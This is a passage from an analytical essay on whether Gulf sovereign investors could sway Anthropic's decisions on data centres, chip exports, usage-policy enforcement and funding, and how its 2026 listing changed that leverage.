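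It may have left the shareholders out because stakes of around 1% with no special rights pose little threat. But the administration was also courting Gulf investment and had approved MGX as a part-owner of TikTok's American business, so it would have been awkward to argue that MGX's money made a company dangerous. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that the stakes are harmless.

### How much silence proves

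The state funds' formal rights give them almost no influence. That leaves the soft power Amodei described, where the hope of future money changes what a company does. The best available test is Anthropic's conduct since it first took Gulf money in September 2025. Most of the evidence is that no breach has become public, and how much that shows depends on how visible a breach would be.

Suppose a careful outsider initially thinks there is a 20% chance (an invented figure) that Anthropic has broken a particular commitment, and then sees no sign of a breach.

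- If 95% of breaches of this kind would become public, the suspicion should fall from 20% to about 1%.
- If only 10% would become public, it should fall from 20% to about 18%.

A large data centre in the desert is close to the first case, and a finance executive who suggests delaying a policy paper is close to the second.

### Data centres

Anthropic appears to have kept its promise not to build in the Middle East. Its large announced commitments are for data centres in the United States and for capacity from American cloud companies, and it has no known data centre or training run in the Gulf. The Intercept reported in June 2026 on Anthropic's silence about MGX, and it would probably have reported a Gulf data centre, a bigger story, if it had found one.

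This shows resistance only if someone asked Anthropic to do otherwise, and no such request is on record. The subject could easily have come up, since MGX invests in data centres and its sister company is building a very large one. Anthropic also had plenty of capacity on offer in the United States, from suppliers willing to lend it the money to rent it.

The promise also leaves unclear whether another company could serve Claude from the Emirates. Amazon and Microsoft both run data centres there and sell Claude to their cloud customers, so either could serve it from Abu Dhabi or Dubai without Anthropic building anything or training a model there. This would be much less dangerous than training there, but it would put a finished model on hardware that the Emirati government could seize. Anthropic's plan to bring its best models "on soil" in Singapore makes the question harder to avoid, since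 an Emirati official could reasonably ask for the same service.

### Chip exports

Influence would be easiest to suspect in Anthropic's position on chips. In spring 2025 the company defended a rule that restricted chip exports to the Gulf as well as to China. In November 2025, two months after Qatar's first investment, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company.

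In January 2026, while Anthropic was negotiating Series G, Amodei wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that undemocratic countries with large data centres pose some danger, because their governments could seize the data centres and use the AI inside. He was less worried about these countries than about China, since they don't develop leading models. The warning is mild and doesn't name the Emirates or Saudi Arabia, though it covers countries like them. Amodei chose to include it even though MGX was about to invest.

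Anthropic defended firm limits on the Gulf before it had Gulf shareholders and gave only a mild warning afterwards, which could be a sign of soft power. But Amodei had been lukewarm about the diffusion rule before any Gulf government bought shares from the company, so he may never have cared about it as much as his policy staff did. And once the administration had rescinded the rule and signed the Gulf deals, Anthropic was already on bad terms with Washington and had little to gain from fighting them again, whoever its investors were.

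Anthropic still supports export controls in general, but it has not clearly said whether G42 and Humain should get the chips. Of the export limits it supported that were dropped in May 2025, it has kept arguing for the ones that hurt China and gone fairly quiet about the ones that hurt its shareholders' governments. Shareholder influence could explain this, but so could an ordinary judgement about which limits are worth arguing for.

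### Usage rules

Very little is public about how Anthropic enforces its usage policy in the Gulf. The policy forbids several things a government might want to do, including some forms of surveillance and censorship. Anthropic enforces it mostly by closing accounts, and publishes only a selection of cases.

In one of those cases, in April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial influence operation that had used Claude to run fake political personas for several clients. One set of messages promoted the Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Anthropic banned the accounts and published a report but did not name the client. It had no Gulf investors from its own funding rounds at the time, so the case serves as a baseline. If it exposed a similar operation now, with MGX holding more than $20 billion of its stock, that would be real evidence of independence.

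The nearest thing to such evidence is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic kept its rules on surveillance and weapons when its most powerful customer asked it to drop them, and it suffered for it. It is therefore unlikely to give in easily to a fund with 1% of its shares. The comparison is imperfect because the Pentagon made an open demand that Anthropic could refuse in public, while soft power works without demands. The surveillance rule Anthropic defended was also about Americans, so the dispute is little evidence of what the company would do for an Emirati dissident.

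### Conditions and special treatment

There is the least evidence on whether the remaining commitments, to keep the investments purely financial and to refuse conditions, have been kept. Board membership is public, and no Gulf fund has a director on Anthropic's board, but a side letter, a private briefing or early access to a model would probably not become public. There are no reports of Anthropic accepting or refusing a condition from a Gulf investor.

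Unlike this silence, a fund leaving a round and telling a reporter that Anthropic had refused its terms would be evidence of resistance. So would Anthropic criticising an Emirati project by name while it was raising money. The May 2026 paper on authoritarian AI comes closest, because Anthropic could have held it back until after Series H if it feared offending its Gulf investors. But the paper's examples came from China, so publishing it carried very little risk of offending investors in Abu Dhabi.

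Anthropic has probably kept the commitments that outsiders can check. It has not shown that it would keep its other commitments under pressure, and it may never have had to.

### Why the next round matters

An investor has leverage over the next round only if the company can't replace its money. Suppose a company has to raise $30 billion. If investors offer $60 billion, a fund offering $2 billion of that can withdraw and the company will still raise enough. If they offer $31 billion, the same fund could leave the company short by withdrawing, so the company will take its views on data centres seriously. Series G was much closer to the first case.

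Anthropic can't be sure whether its next funding round will be easy or hard to fill, so investors can have soft power even in good years. State funds have more of it than most investors because they can invest very large sums when others are frightened.

### What the listing changed

The IPO weakened this leverage in several ways, most obviously by leaving Anthropic with a great deal of money. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale alongside it, according to Zinner, on top of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz found in the October filing. The total of about $248 billion is three and a half times the $70.7 billion of commitments that fall due in the year to September 2027. Unless something goes badly wrong, Anthropic doesn't need a new investor for a while.

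A listed company can also sell new shares to thousands of buyers at the market price. If MGX stays away, the price may be slightly lower, but no single fund can hold up the sale. Conversations with investors also become more restricted, because American rules stop a listed company from giving important information to selected shareholders unless it publishes the information or they agree to keep it confidential, which usually means not trading on it. A fund that wants to remain free to trade therefore learns most things at the same time as the public.

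The private sale raised $26 billion without any state fund, though some of that money was not new. Google's $10 billion counted against the $20 billion that Anthropic could still request from it under an earlier agreement, and AMD's $2.5 billion went towards a purchase it had already promised.

The listing also let existing investors threaten to sell their shares, which they could not do before. Quickly selling a stake as large as GIC's would push the price down and annoy employees who own shares. But GIC would lose money on the sale, and investors had just ordered several times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, so the market could absorb the stake in time.

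The state funds could regain soft power over Anthropic in a slump. Anthropic's commitments had grown to roughly $900 billion by the final prospectus, and its cash covers a little over a quarter of that. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new shareholders. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so it depends on much more growth. If growth stalled and the share price collapsed, Anthropic might again have to negotiate privately with a few very rich institutions, including the state funds, and from a weaker position than before the IPO.

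Anthropic has permanently lost the power to choose its shareholders. In 2024 it could keep Saudi Arabia out of the FTX sale, but since November 2026 the kingdom's Public Investment Fund has been able to buy Class A shares on Nasdaq like anyone else. The fund would have to disclose its holding if it exceeded 5% of the class, which would cost over $50 billion at the price on the second day of trading. A smaller purchase needs no consent from Anthropic. But the money would go to whoever sold the shares, so Anthropic would have no particular reason to be grateful.
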